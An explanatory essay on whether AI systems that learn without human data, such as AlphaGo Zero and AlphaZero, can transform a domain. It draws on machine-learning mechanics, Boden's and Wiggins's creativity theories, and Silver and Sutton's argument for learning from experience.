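# Learning without human data, and whether it lets a machine transform a domain

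## Training data, self-play and three kinds of creativity

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task through data or experience, without a programmer writing out the skill in full. The data often comes from people. For example, a program can learn Go, an East Asian board game of surrounding territory, from records of games between strong players. It can also learn by self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Halina (2021) recounts in *Insightful artificial intelligence* that AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind's later program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play without any human games, beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 (Halina, 2021).

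Can a machine that learns a domain without any human examples change that domain, or only search it? The answer depends partly on where the system's skill comes from, which is a question for machine learning, and partly on what counts as changing a domain, which most writers define using ideas from the theory of creativity.

### Learning by imitation

A system's training distribution is the range of examples it learns from and how often each occurs. Suppose a teacher records 1,000 games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) between pupils, of which 600 open in the centre, 400 in a corner and none on an edge square. A system trained on these games has a training distribution made up of those proportions and the proportions of moves played in each later position.

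A program that learns by imitation adjusts its internal numbers until the probabilities it gives to moves match how often those moves appear in the records. This doesn't require the results of the games. On an empty board, the program learns to open in the centre about 60% of the time, in a corner about 40%, and on an edge almost never.

Language models start out the same way, with text instead of moves. As Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, and training raises this probability for text in the training set. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model.

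Nothing in the procedure favours good moves over common ones, and that is why imitators tend to reproduce their examples. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn the point into a short proof. Suppose k players contributed equally to the records. The best possible imitation is then the average of the k players' move probabilities. Now give each player a score, the average reward that their moves earn. The score depends linearly on the move probabilities, so the imitator's score is also an average:

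imitator's score = (score of player 1 + … + score of player k) / k

An average never exceeds its largest member, so the imitator never beats the best player in the records.

There is a way round this, though. Say three pupils face the same threat and find the blocking move 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A faithful imitator finds it 70% of the time. But if the program always plays its single most probable move, it blocks every time and outplays all three pupils. In effect it takes a majority vote. (The technical name is low-temperature sampling, where a lower temperature puts more weight on the likeliest options.)

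Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess. They trained models on the written moves of human games on Lichess, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings, and capped the players' strength. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 rating points both played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose the most probable move. A third model, with a cap of 1500, did not outperform the players it learned from, and Zhang and colleagues link such failures to a lack of diversity in the games. This fits the mechanism, because a vote removes blunders that differ from player to player but keeps mistakes that most of the players share.

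*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes besides voting by which an imitator can outdo its sources. A model can follow whichever source is competent on the topic at hand, provided that people write more about what they understand. It can also combine facts that no single source held together, as when one writer records where a person was born and another records which country the town is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a small language model on text about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each had only a fifth of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly. All three routes require sources that differ from one another.

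### What it could mean to escape the examples

So an imitator can escape its examples in the sense of performing better than anyone who produced them. People also use "escape" to mean performing well on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those in training. For systems that act in an environment, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the mismatch with training may lie in the starting situation, what the system observes, how the environment responds, or the reward.

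Networks often succeed out of distribution, but the training data alone cannot guarantee it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits the data is to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. Another is to do that if the pixel is red and the reverse if it is yellow. Both rules are correct on every training photo, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow. Which rule the network learns depends on the default biases of its learning method. Aaronson and colleagues prove that rules which use only a few features will carry over to new data if it resembles the training data on the features that matter, however much the rest differs.

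Another sense of escape concerns the kind of novelty in the output. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three kinds in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). If the known examples are points on a line drawn across a sheet of paper, interpolation fills in the gaps between them, and extrapolation continues the line past its ends. Hyperpolation, Ord's own term, reaches points elsewhere on the sheet. This can work even though there are no examples off the line. Someone who sees the curved edge of a patch of lamplight on a wall can infer the whole cone of light in the room, because the cone is a simpler shape than the slice of it visible on the wall.

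### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning replaces examples of good behaviour with a reward, a number that measures how well the learner did. Training adjusts the learner to maximise this reward. In noughts and crosses, the reward might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, given only when the game ends.

The learner also needs a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions and usually gives a probability for each one. A simple policy for noughts and crosses is to play the move currently rated best nine times in ten and a random legal move otherwise. Without the random moves, the program might never try a good move that it currently rates poorly.

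To judge which move looks best, the program keeps value estimates, which predict the final result from a given position. At first it has no information, so every unfinished position gets ½. Each time play moves from one position to the next, the program shifts the earlier estimate a little towards the later one:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (estimate of next position − old estimate)

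Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the program completes a row. The winning position is worth 1, so the estimate for the position just before it rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The next time a game passes through that earlier position, the estimate for the position before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over thousands of games, the result affects estimates for positions closer and closer to the opening, and the policy changes as the estimates do.

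If both players in these games use the same table of estimates, the program is learning by self-play. It trains only on its own games, which include no human moves, so the distribution of its training data shifts as its play improves. People still specify the legal moves and the reward.

Developers often combine the two methods. They usually train a language model to imitate text first, and then, as Franceschelli and Musolesi describe, give it a shorter round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers people approve of or answers with properties such as correctness.

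### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Most of the debate about machine creativity uses terms supplied by Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Boden calls a person creative if they can produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the individual or new in history. A program that discovered a centuries-old chess opening through self-play would have found something new to the program but not new in history.

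Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. A computer can pair ideas at random endlessly, but a pairing is valuable only if some intelligible link connects the ideas. Boden's best computer example in 2010 was JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles (a depressed train is a "low-comotive"). It needed templates for nine types of joke and a network of more than 30,000 words with their sounds, spellings and meanings.

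The other two kinds depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space: "any disciplined way of thinking" that a social group knows and values. Examples include styles of painting, theories in chemistry and ways of cooking. People learn these from their culture instead of inventing them alone. Exploratory creativity finds new and valuable things within such a space. A street artist does this by discovering how to capture the hint of a smile, which the established style already allowed. Some spaces leave more to find than others. People have already made every possible move in noughts and crosses, but the space of possible moves in chess, though finite, is astronomically large.

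Transformational creativity changes the space itself, making possible ideas that people could not have had before. Boden's standard example, which Luke and Cronin retell in *Transformation Is All You Need*, is August Kekulé's discovery that benzene is a ring. Chemists had not previously counted rings among the possible shapes of such a molecule. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes another of Boden's formulations, in which transformation means altering or dropping one or more of a space's "defining dimensions". Ord sees a close connection between transformational creativity and hyperpolation.

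Researchers have found it easier to build tests for combination and exploration than for transformation. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents small artificial tasks for the first two and leaves out transformation. In one, a hidden network links each parent to several children, and each training example lists two siblings followed by their parent. The model has to produce new, correct triplets. Its score is the share of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training set and different from one another. Models that learned to predict one token at a time scored lower and copied more training examples than models that learned to predict several tokens together. Every correct triplet comes from the same distribution as the examples, so the test measures novelty inside that distribution.

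Boden thought computers were capable of transformation. The National Humanities Center essay describes evolutionary art programs that make random changes to their own rules and sometimes produce images with no visible relation to their predecessors. Choosing which images to keep was the hard part, and a person usually did it because nobody could state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. In science, the criteria for judging results are often clear enough to automate.

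### Wiggins's three sets of rules

Boden's account is vague about what a conceptual space consists of, and so about what one would have to change to transform it. Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist, proposed an answer in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006). Wiggins starts from a universe of everything anyone could conceive of, and describes creative work in it with three sets of rules. Validity rules define what counts as an instance of the thing in question, and so mark out the conceptual space within the universe. Search rules describe how a particular creator moves around. Value rules determine which finds are worth having.

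Separating validity from search is useful because people who agree on what is valid can search in different ways. An expert organist and a struggling student may accept the same rules for harmonising a hymn tune in the style of Bach but use very different techniques. A creator's technique may also never reach some valid ideas.

For Wiggins, transformation means changing either the validity rules or the search rules. Kekulé changed the validity rules of a piece of chemistry. The value rules did not change, because chemists still judged a theory by whether it explained the data, and the ring explained the data better. Wiggins thinks Boden meant a change to the validity rules when she wrote of transformation. Changing one's search rules is a smaller, more personal change, which may bring new ideas within reach but leaves the agreed space as it was. A rare find inside an old space can still matter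 more than a rule change that lets in one dull new idea.

The boundary between exploration and transformation is not entirely firm. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher who commented on Boden's essay, uses rugby as an example. A team that invents a new tactic explores the game, and the governing body transforms it by revising the laws. But the governing body is also searching through possible sets of laws for one that keeps players safe and spectators interested. Wiggins agrees and treats transformation as exploration at the level of the rules, provided that the creator is in some sense aware of its own rules. A lucky accident would count as serendipity instead. Luke and Cronin go further and drop validity rules altogether. In their view, a ring was never invalid for Kekulé, only too unusual to come readily to mind, so his discovery was a change in how he searched.

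Noughts and crosses is small enough to show all three sets at once.

| Rules | In noughts and crosses | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Players take turns to mark an empty square on a three-by-three grid; play stops at three in a row or a full board | Use a four-by-four grid |
| Search | Take the centre if it is free; block any threat | Open in a corner, since only a reply in the centre then avoids defeat against best play |
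| Value | A win beats a draw, and a draw beats a loss | Whoever completes a row loses |

The pupils whose games the teacher wrote down never opened on an edge. An edge opening is valid for a program that imitates them, but the program is very unlikely to reach it. The program that learns from reward will soon try it through its random moves, and with good play on both sides its estimate for that opening will settle near ½, the value of a draw. Its designer wrote the legal moves and the reward into the program before the first game, so training changed the estimates that guide the search but not the validity rules or the value rules.

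Now suppose the pupils had come to see opening in the centre as simply the way to play. A program that opens elsewhere would break no rule in the table. But Boden's conceptual space is a group's way of thinking, and writers disagree about whether such a habit is part of the space or only a common choice within it.

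## How AlphaGo learned from human games and AlphaGo Zero from none

AlphaGo first learned by imitation, like the program that copied the pupils' noughts and crosses. But a program can't check every possible game of Go, because a typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network picked out the moves worth considering. A value network estimated who would win from a position, so the program didn't have to follow every line of play to the end.

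### Learning from people, then from self-play

DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human moves, using 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server, by players with high ranks there (6 to 9 dan). On positions held back for testing, the move the network rated most likely matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

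A copy of this network then improved through self-play, in over a million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made all the network's moves in a game a little more likely after a win and a little less likely after a loss. Varying the opponents kept it from learning tricks that worked against only one of them. After a day, it won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from.

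The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind used complete human games, the network memorised who had won each game instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. So DeepMind generated 30 million new games and used one position from each. The imitating network chose the early moves, the program then made one random legal move, and the stronger self-play network finished the game for both sides. The value network learned to predict the final result from the position right after the random move. It therefore trained on many positions that followed moves no sensible player would choose.

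### Searching ahead

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which simulated lines of play and concentrated on the promising ones. Each simulation followed a line of moves from the current position to the edge of what the search had explored. AlphaGo evaluated the position it reached there by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played to the end by a small, crude policy that had also learned from human moves. The search then added this average to the record of every move along the line.

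At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the total is the number of visits to all the moves available in the position. The constant c controls how much the program explores. Everything after Q is a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher P and shrinks with each visit to the move.

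Suppose a position has three possible moves, the search has run 100 simulations from it, and c is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 59 | 0.12 | 0.6 × 10 / 60 = 0.100 | 0.220 |
| B | 0.3 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 10 / 40 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.283 |

The search tries C next, even though it has the worst average, because two visits are too few to rule it out. If the new evaluation is +0.40, C's average rises to 0.10 and its score to about 0.35, so the search tries C again. If the evaluation is −0.50, the average drops to −0.20 and the score to about 0.05, and the search goes back to A.

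When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, which may come from a few lucky simulations.

The probabilities P came from the network that imitated people, so human games influenced AlphaGo's search on every move. The network that had improved by self-play was stronger, but the imitator worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

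This version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5 games to 0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol in March 2016 had larger networks. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo had played against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

### Move 37

The match with Lee Sedol is best known for move 37 of the second game, on 10 March 2016, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A Go proverb quoted by Halina recommends high moves (on the fourth line) for influence and low moves (on the third) for territory, so a move on the fifth line followed neither part of the advice.

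Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Lee thought for about 15 minutes before replying. Fan Hui found the move odd and then beautiful. "It's not a human move," he told Wired, as quoted on the blog rfmcdonald. AlphaGo won the game, and after the match Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, cited the move as an example of creativity because it lay outside the way of playing that people had developed over thousands of years.

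AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played move 37, so the move doesn't show what a machine does when it learns without people. Even the estimate that a human would play the move 1 time in 10,000 depends on this training, because a program needs a model of human play to estimate how rarely a human would make a move.

The selection formula shows roughly how a move with such a low probability could be chosen. If P is 0.0001 and c is 5, the setting for the Fan Hui match, the move has a Q of 0 and a bonus of 0.0005 × √(total visits) before its first visit. If the favourite has an average of 0.1 and so many visits that its own bonus is close to zero, the search first tries the unlikely move at around 40,000 total visits, when that move's bonus reaches 0.1. A program running about 1,000 rollouts a second on each of many processor threads can reach that total quickly.

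Suppose the first evaluation is +0.3. The score of the unlikely move rises to about 0.35, well above the favourite's, and the search keeps returning to it as long as its average stays high. The move's low P matters less and less because it affects only the bonus. But AlphaGo won't play the move until it has more visits than the favourite. The match program helped by searching longer whenever the most visited move didn't have the highest average.

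Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the move's high average must have come from the value network, and so from self-play, because the rollout policy had learned only from human positions. This seems likely, though rollouts end in real wins and losses and could also have favoured the move. Bailey also points out that AlphaGo might never have found it. Self-play might not have led to similar positions, and the search described in the 2016 paper isn't guaranteed to try every legal move. An untried move's bonus keeps growing, but the program can run out of time before trying it.

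AlphaGo's training on human games made move 37 an unlikely candidate, but self-play and search together led it to play the move anyway. AlphaGo therefore did more than copy human play, but this doesn't show what a system would do without any human games.

There are also reasons not to read too much into the 1 in 10,000 figure. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match, so a person can also play a move rated that unlikely. The rating also depends on which games the policy network learned from. KataGo, a later and stronger program that learns by self-play, gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before it searches. Hassabis calls the move decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later, but stronger programs rate it as a good move that hardly changed AlphaGo's chance of winning.

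### Starting from random play

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned without human games. It started with the rules of Go and a network whose internal numbers were random. Whether it had other built-in knowledge is disputed. It also dropped the rollouts and replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with one network that has two outputs. For any position, the first output, p, gives the probability of playing on each of the 361 points and of passing. The second, v, predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 to +1.

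Before each move of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, using almost the same selection formula as AlphaGo. It then converted the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If three moves received 1,120, 320 and 160 visits, then π was 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picked moves at random according to these probabilities, which gave it varied positions to learn from. After that, it played the most visited move.

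At the end of the game, every position in it had two targets: the search probabilities π, and the result z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusted the network to reduce a single number, the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player won, this part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

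The second part measures how far the network's move probabilities were from those of the search. The expression πᵀ log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability for a move times the logarithm of the network's probability for it. With π as above and network probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this part of the loss is 0.89. It would fall to its minimum, 0.80, if the network matched the search exactly.

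The last part adds up the squares of all the network's internal numbers, θ, and multiplies the sum by a small constant (not the c in the selection formula). This penalty discourages extreme values, which tend to make the network fit the training games too closely.

AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation, but it imitated its own search. The search usually chose better moves than the network could without searching, because it looked at what might follow. Training taught the network to choose those moves directly, so the next search started from a better guess. At first, when the network's estimates were worthless, the useful information came from the scores of finished games, much as value estimates in noughts and crosses spread backwards from the end of the game.

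AlphaGo Zero also needed some randomness to keep exploring, so at the start of each search it mixed random noise into the probabilities P, with the noise making up a quarter of the total. In training, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occasionally get a large boost by chance, but the search could still reject the move if it was bad.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had already reached master level at backgammon by playing itself and updating its value estimates after each move. But DeepMind had trouble getting self-play to work in Go without human games. In a public question session in 2017, Silver said that the team's first attempts were "quite unstable", and credited the search with fixing this. Methods that adjust the policy slightly after each game can lose earlier improvements, whereas a search gives the network a much better policy to copy. As another safeguard,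 AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game trial against the current best.

Silver and colleagues report that after three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences, and later more often played variations that professionals didn't know. But it was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things people learn.

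### The match results

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The second used a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

| Program | Training started from | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Human games | Fan Hui | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Human games | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
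| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Human games | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Random play | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random play | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

The match that ended 100–0 used the same time limits as the one in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48.

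Part of AlphaGo Zero's margin came from its better network rather than from the lack of human data. Silver and colleagues measured the network's effect by training four designs on the same set of games. A more modern type of network added over 600 points of Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Both improvements would also have helped a program that learned from human games.

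Search at playing time mattered even more. With five seconds per move, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185. When it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without searching, its rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

Matches between related programs can also mislead. Silver warned in the question session that a program trained by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself, so handicap games between AlphaGo versions are a poor guide to handicap games against people. The same concern makes the exact margins in the table hard to interpret, although it can hardly explain a score of 100–0 against a program that had beaten one of the world's best players.

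### A comparison with human-trained networks

Silver and colleagues compared the two kinds of data more directly by training AlphaGo Zero's network design for three days on human games from KGS. They then measured how often each network's top-ranked move matched the move played in a separate collection of professional games. The human-trained network matched in 54.3% of positions, while AlphaGo Zero's network matched in 49.0% after the three-day run and 51.3% after the 40-day run. Yet the self-play player was beating the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training.

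The paper contradicts itself on whether the human-trained network was better at predicting who won the professional games. Silver and colleagues write in the main text that it was. But the errors they list are 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 and 0.180 for AlphaGo Zero's two networks, and a lower error is better. If the listed figures are right, AlphaGo Zero's networks predicted the winners more accurately, even though they had never seen a human game.

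The experiment shows that predicting human moves and playing well are different skills, since a program can become much stronger than an imitator while being worse at guessing what a professional will do. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The percentages are weak evidence for that, because the human-trained network also missed the professional's move nearly half the time, and the gap between the networks is only three to five percentage points. If anything, I think they are evidence of similarity, since a program with no human examples picked the professional's move from hundreds of legal moves about half the time.

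The experiment does not show that human games hold a learner back, because the two networks differed in how they learned as well as in what they learned from. The human-trained network learned only to copy amateurs' moves, with no self-play to improve on them. AlphaGo Zero's network copied a search that kept getting stronger. A cleaner test would run the same self-play algorithm on two networks, only one of which had first been trained on human games.

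AlphaGo Master is close to that second program. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games. It also used handcrafted rollouts and input features, so its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games. The loss does show that a program trained without human games can become stronger than the best version of AlphaGo trained with them.

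### From Go to chess and shogi

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, learned each game separately from random play. The researchers changed the value estimate to allow for draws and removed a step that had relied on the symmetry of the Go board. They updated one network continually instead of testing each new network against the old one.

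AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the shogi program Elmo in under two. During training, 5,000 of Google's chips generated the games it learned from. In matches of 100 games at one minute per move, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its network to choose which ones to examine.

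## The view that human data limits what a machine can discover

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, expect the rest of AI to develop as Go programs did. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the strongest systems will soon learn mostly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting and observing what happens. Examples include the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself and the error message a program gets when it runs code it has just written.

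Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human data records what people already know. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in it.
2. People who judge a system's ideas in advance won't reward an idea they underrate, so the system won't learn to produce such ideas.
3. Human data also contains mistaken ways of thinking. A system inherits these and can correct them only by testing them against the world.
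4. A system that is to go far beyond human knowledge must therefore learn mainly from experience.

### New knowledge and old records

The first premise is hard to deny, because a theorem that nobody has proved is not written down anywhere. But a result missing from the records can still follow from them, just as every theorem of geometry follows from axioms that textbooks have printed for centuries.

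The premise is stronger for facts that nobody has observed. Existing papers may not show whether a new drug works, and Silver and Sutton note that even a drug designed with AI's help needs trials that take time. In mathematics, though, a system could in principle discover new results by searching and checking what it finds, and the premise doesn't rule out starting with what people know.

Silver and Sutton also wrote in 2025 that developers had used up, or soon would, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system. Any fixed stock of data eventually has this problem. A program learns less from a collection of amateur Go games once it plays better than the amateurs, whereas in self-play its opponent gets stronger as it does.

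Sutton had made a broader version of this point in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", where he argued that methods which improve with more computation, such as search and learning, beat methods that build in what people know about a domain in the long run. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton calls language models both a good and a bad example of the lesson, because they improved enormously as developers added computation but did so by learning from the internet, which is finite.

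### Judges who underrate an idea

The second premise concerns rewards. Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert judges a system's proposal without waiting to see what happens. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences.

One of their examples is a system that suggests cake recipes. Suppose an expert reads two recipes and gives a plain sponge 7 out of 10 and a miso cake 4, but people who eat the cakes give the sponge 6 and the miso cake 8. A system rewarded with the expert's scores learns to suggest the sponge, while one rewarded with the eaters' scores learns to suggest the miso cake. The example is an argument against asking people to predict a result they could observe, but not against human feedback in general, since both rewards come from people.

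AlphaGo's move 37 illustrates the same problem, because a program rewarded by the commentators' first reactions would have learned to avoid such moves.

People can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. A mathematician can check a proof without being able to find it, and Fan Hui came to see move 37 as beautiful. Silver and Sutton therefore seem to go too far when they write that reinforcement learning centred on people keeps systems from going beyond existing human knowledge. Elsewhere they put the limit more carefully, saying that a system can't discover better strategies that its human rater underappreciates. That limit is real, and it matters most for ideas whose merit takes a long time to show.

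### Reasoning from the past

To support the third premise, Silver and Sutton imagine training a system on the reasoning and expert answers of earlier periods, then giving it a physics problem. With data from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained the problem through animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. With data from 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, with data from 300 years ago to Newtonian mechanics, and with data from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system that can't do this will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

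The example is a good argument against a system that only imitates. If answers are rewarded for agreeing with the experts of the day, a better theory gets less reward than the accepted one wherever the two disagree. Reasoning for longer doesn't help if the system judges its reasoning by the same standard.

It is less clear that the system would need experience of its own. Human records contain measurements as well as theories, and sometimes the two conflict. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newtonian mechanics predicts. In 1915, Einstein explained the difference with his general theory of relativity, using observations that other people had made. Training data drawn from the records of 1914 would have included this evidence against Newton's theory, along with a great deal of text that treated the theory as correct.

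The history also doesn't show that inherited ideas held physicists back. The physicists who replaced Newtonian mechanics had studied it, and they needed it to work out which observations it failed to explain. The last step in the example is a prediction, because quantum mechanics is still the accepted theory.

### Insufficient or harmful?

The claim that human data alone can't take a system much further is easily confused with the claim that any human data holds a system back. The second would be a reason to exclude books from training, but the first is compatible with training on every book ever written, as long as the system then learns from experience.

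Most of Silver and Sutton's evidence supports only the first claim. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs made by people and then generated 100 million more. Silver and Sutton also say that future systems will learn "predominantly" from experience, and they expect a small amount of human data to enable a large amount of independent learning.

They even doubt that the two kinds of data are fully separate. In a footnote, they point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of what it experiences. Babies, one of their favourite examples, learn by handling things but also grow up among people who talk to them. Silver showed an audience in Heidelberg a video of a baby picking up and examining toys, according to Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, and Sutton used a similar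 one in a talk described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

Sutton rejects the stronger claim in the Sequoia Capital podcast. He says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that prior knowledge and learning should work together. He complains that they have been opposed in practice because researchers who were fond of human knowledge wanted it to prove the better approach and played down learning. His complaint is about how researchers behave, and it could be true even if human data never harmed a learning system.

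The best evidence for the stronger claim is AlphaGo Zero. Huang and Lin, two investors in Silver's new company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that removing human training and learning purely by self-play raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But AlphaGo Master, which also started from human games, lost to AlphaGo Zero by a score that corresponds to a gap of only about 360 points. If these figures are roughly right, a program that began with human data had already made most of the gain, and Master's other differences from AlphaGo Zero may explain part of the rest.

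Human data could still plausibly do harm. AlphaGo found move 37 even though its training on human games biased it against the move, but nobody knows how many other good moves it missed for the same reason. The results in Go don't show whether more self-play would eventually remove the bias.

Silver also has a reason for leaving out human data that doesn't depend on performance. Harris reports that he said in Heidelberg that giving a system the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which for him is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. A researcher who wants to know whether a machine could discover arithmetic unaided has to keep arithmetic out of its training data, even if including it would produce a more capable machine.

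### From games to the world

Silver and Sutton concede that self-taught systems have so far succeeded mainly on closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward. These systems "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. On their account, training on human text gave AI a breadth that self-play had not, which is why most of the field moved to language models. They think that AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself in the move, and they want to combine that ability with the breadth.

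Part of the gap is that a Go program's designers gave it the rules, so it can compute exactly which position each move leads to. Outside games and formal mathematics, a system usually has to learn a model of how the world responds before it can plan. Sutton said in the podcast that AI still can't learn such a model and then plan with it. His colleague Khurram Javed narrowed this claim to models that use abstractions the system discovered itself.

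Gathering experience can also be slow, expensive or risky. At a panel that Harris describes, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting a system learn to control the magnets that keep protons on course in the Large Hadron Collider. A mistake could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, said that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are fast and nearly free, but experiments on physical systems take time and money. At one experiment an hour, it would take about 560 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

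Silver agreed that the method suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes how to avoid large ones. But the cost of experiments is also a reason to keep human data, because much of it records what people have already learned from experience. A system could learn from reports of beam accidents that they are harmful, without having to cause one.

Silver and Sutton also concede that there are safety risks. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought and expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones, but they acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. They also warn that people have fewer opportunities to step in when a system pursues long-term goals on its own. They see some safety benefits too. A system that keeps learning could detect that its behaviour is distressing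 people and change it, and its designers could build a reward that adapts to such feedback.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Since early 2026, Silver has been testing a more radical idea than the one in the paper. He left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. In a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), the company says its goal is a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without human data. The company expects it to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin say there will be no pre-training and no imitation.

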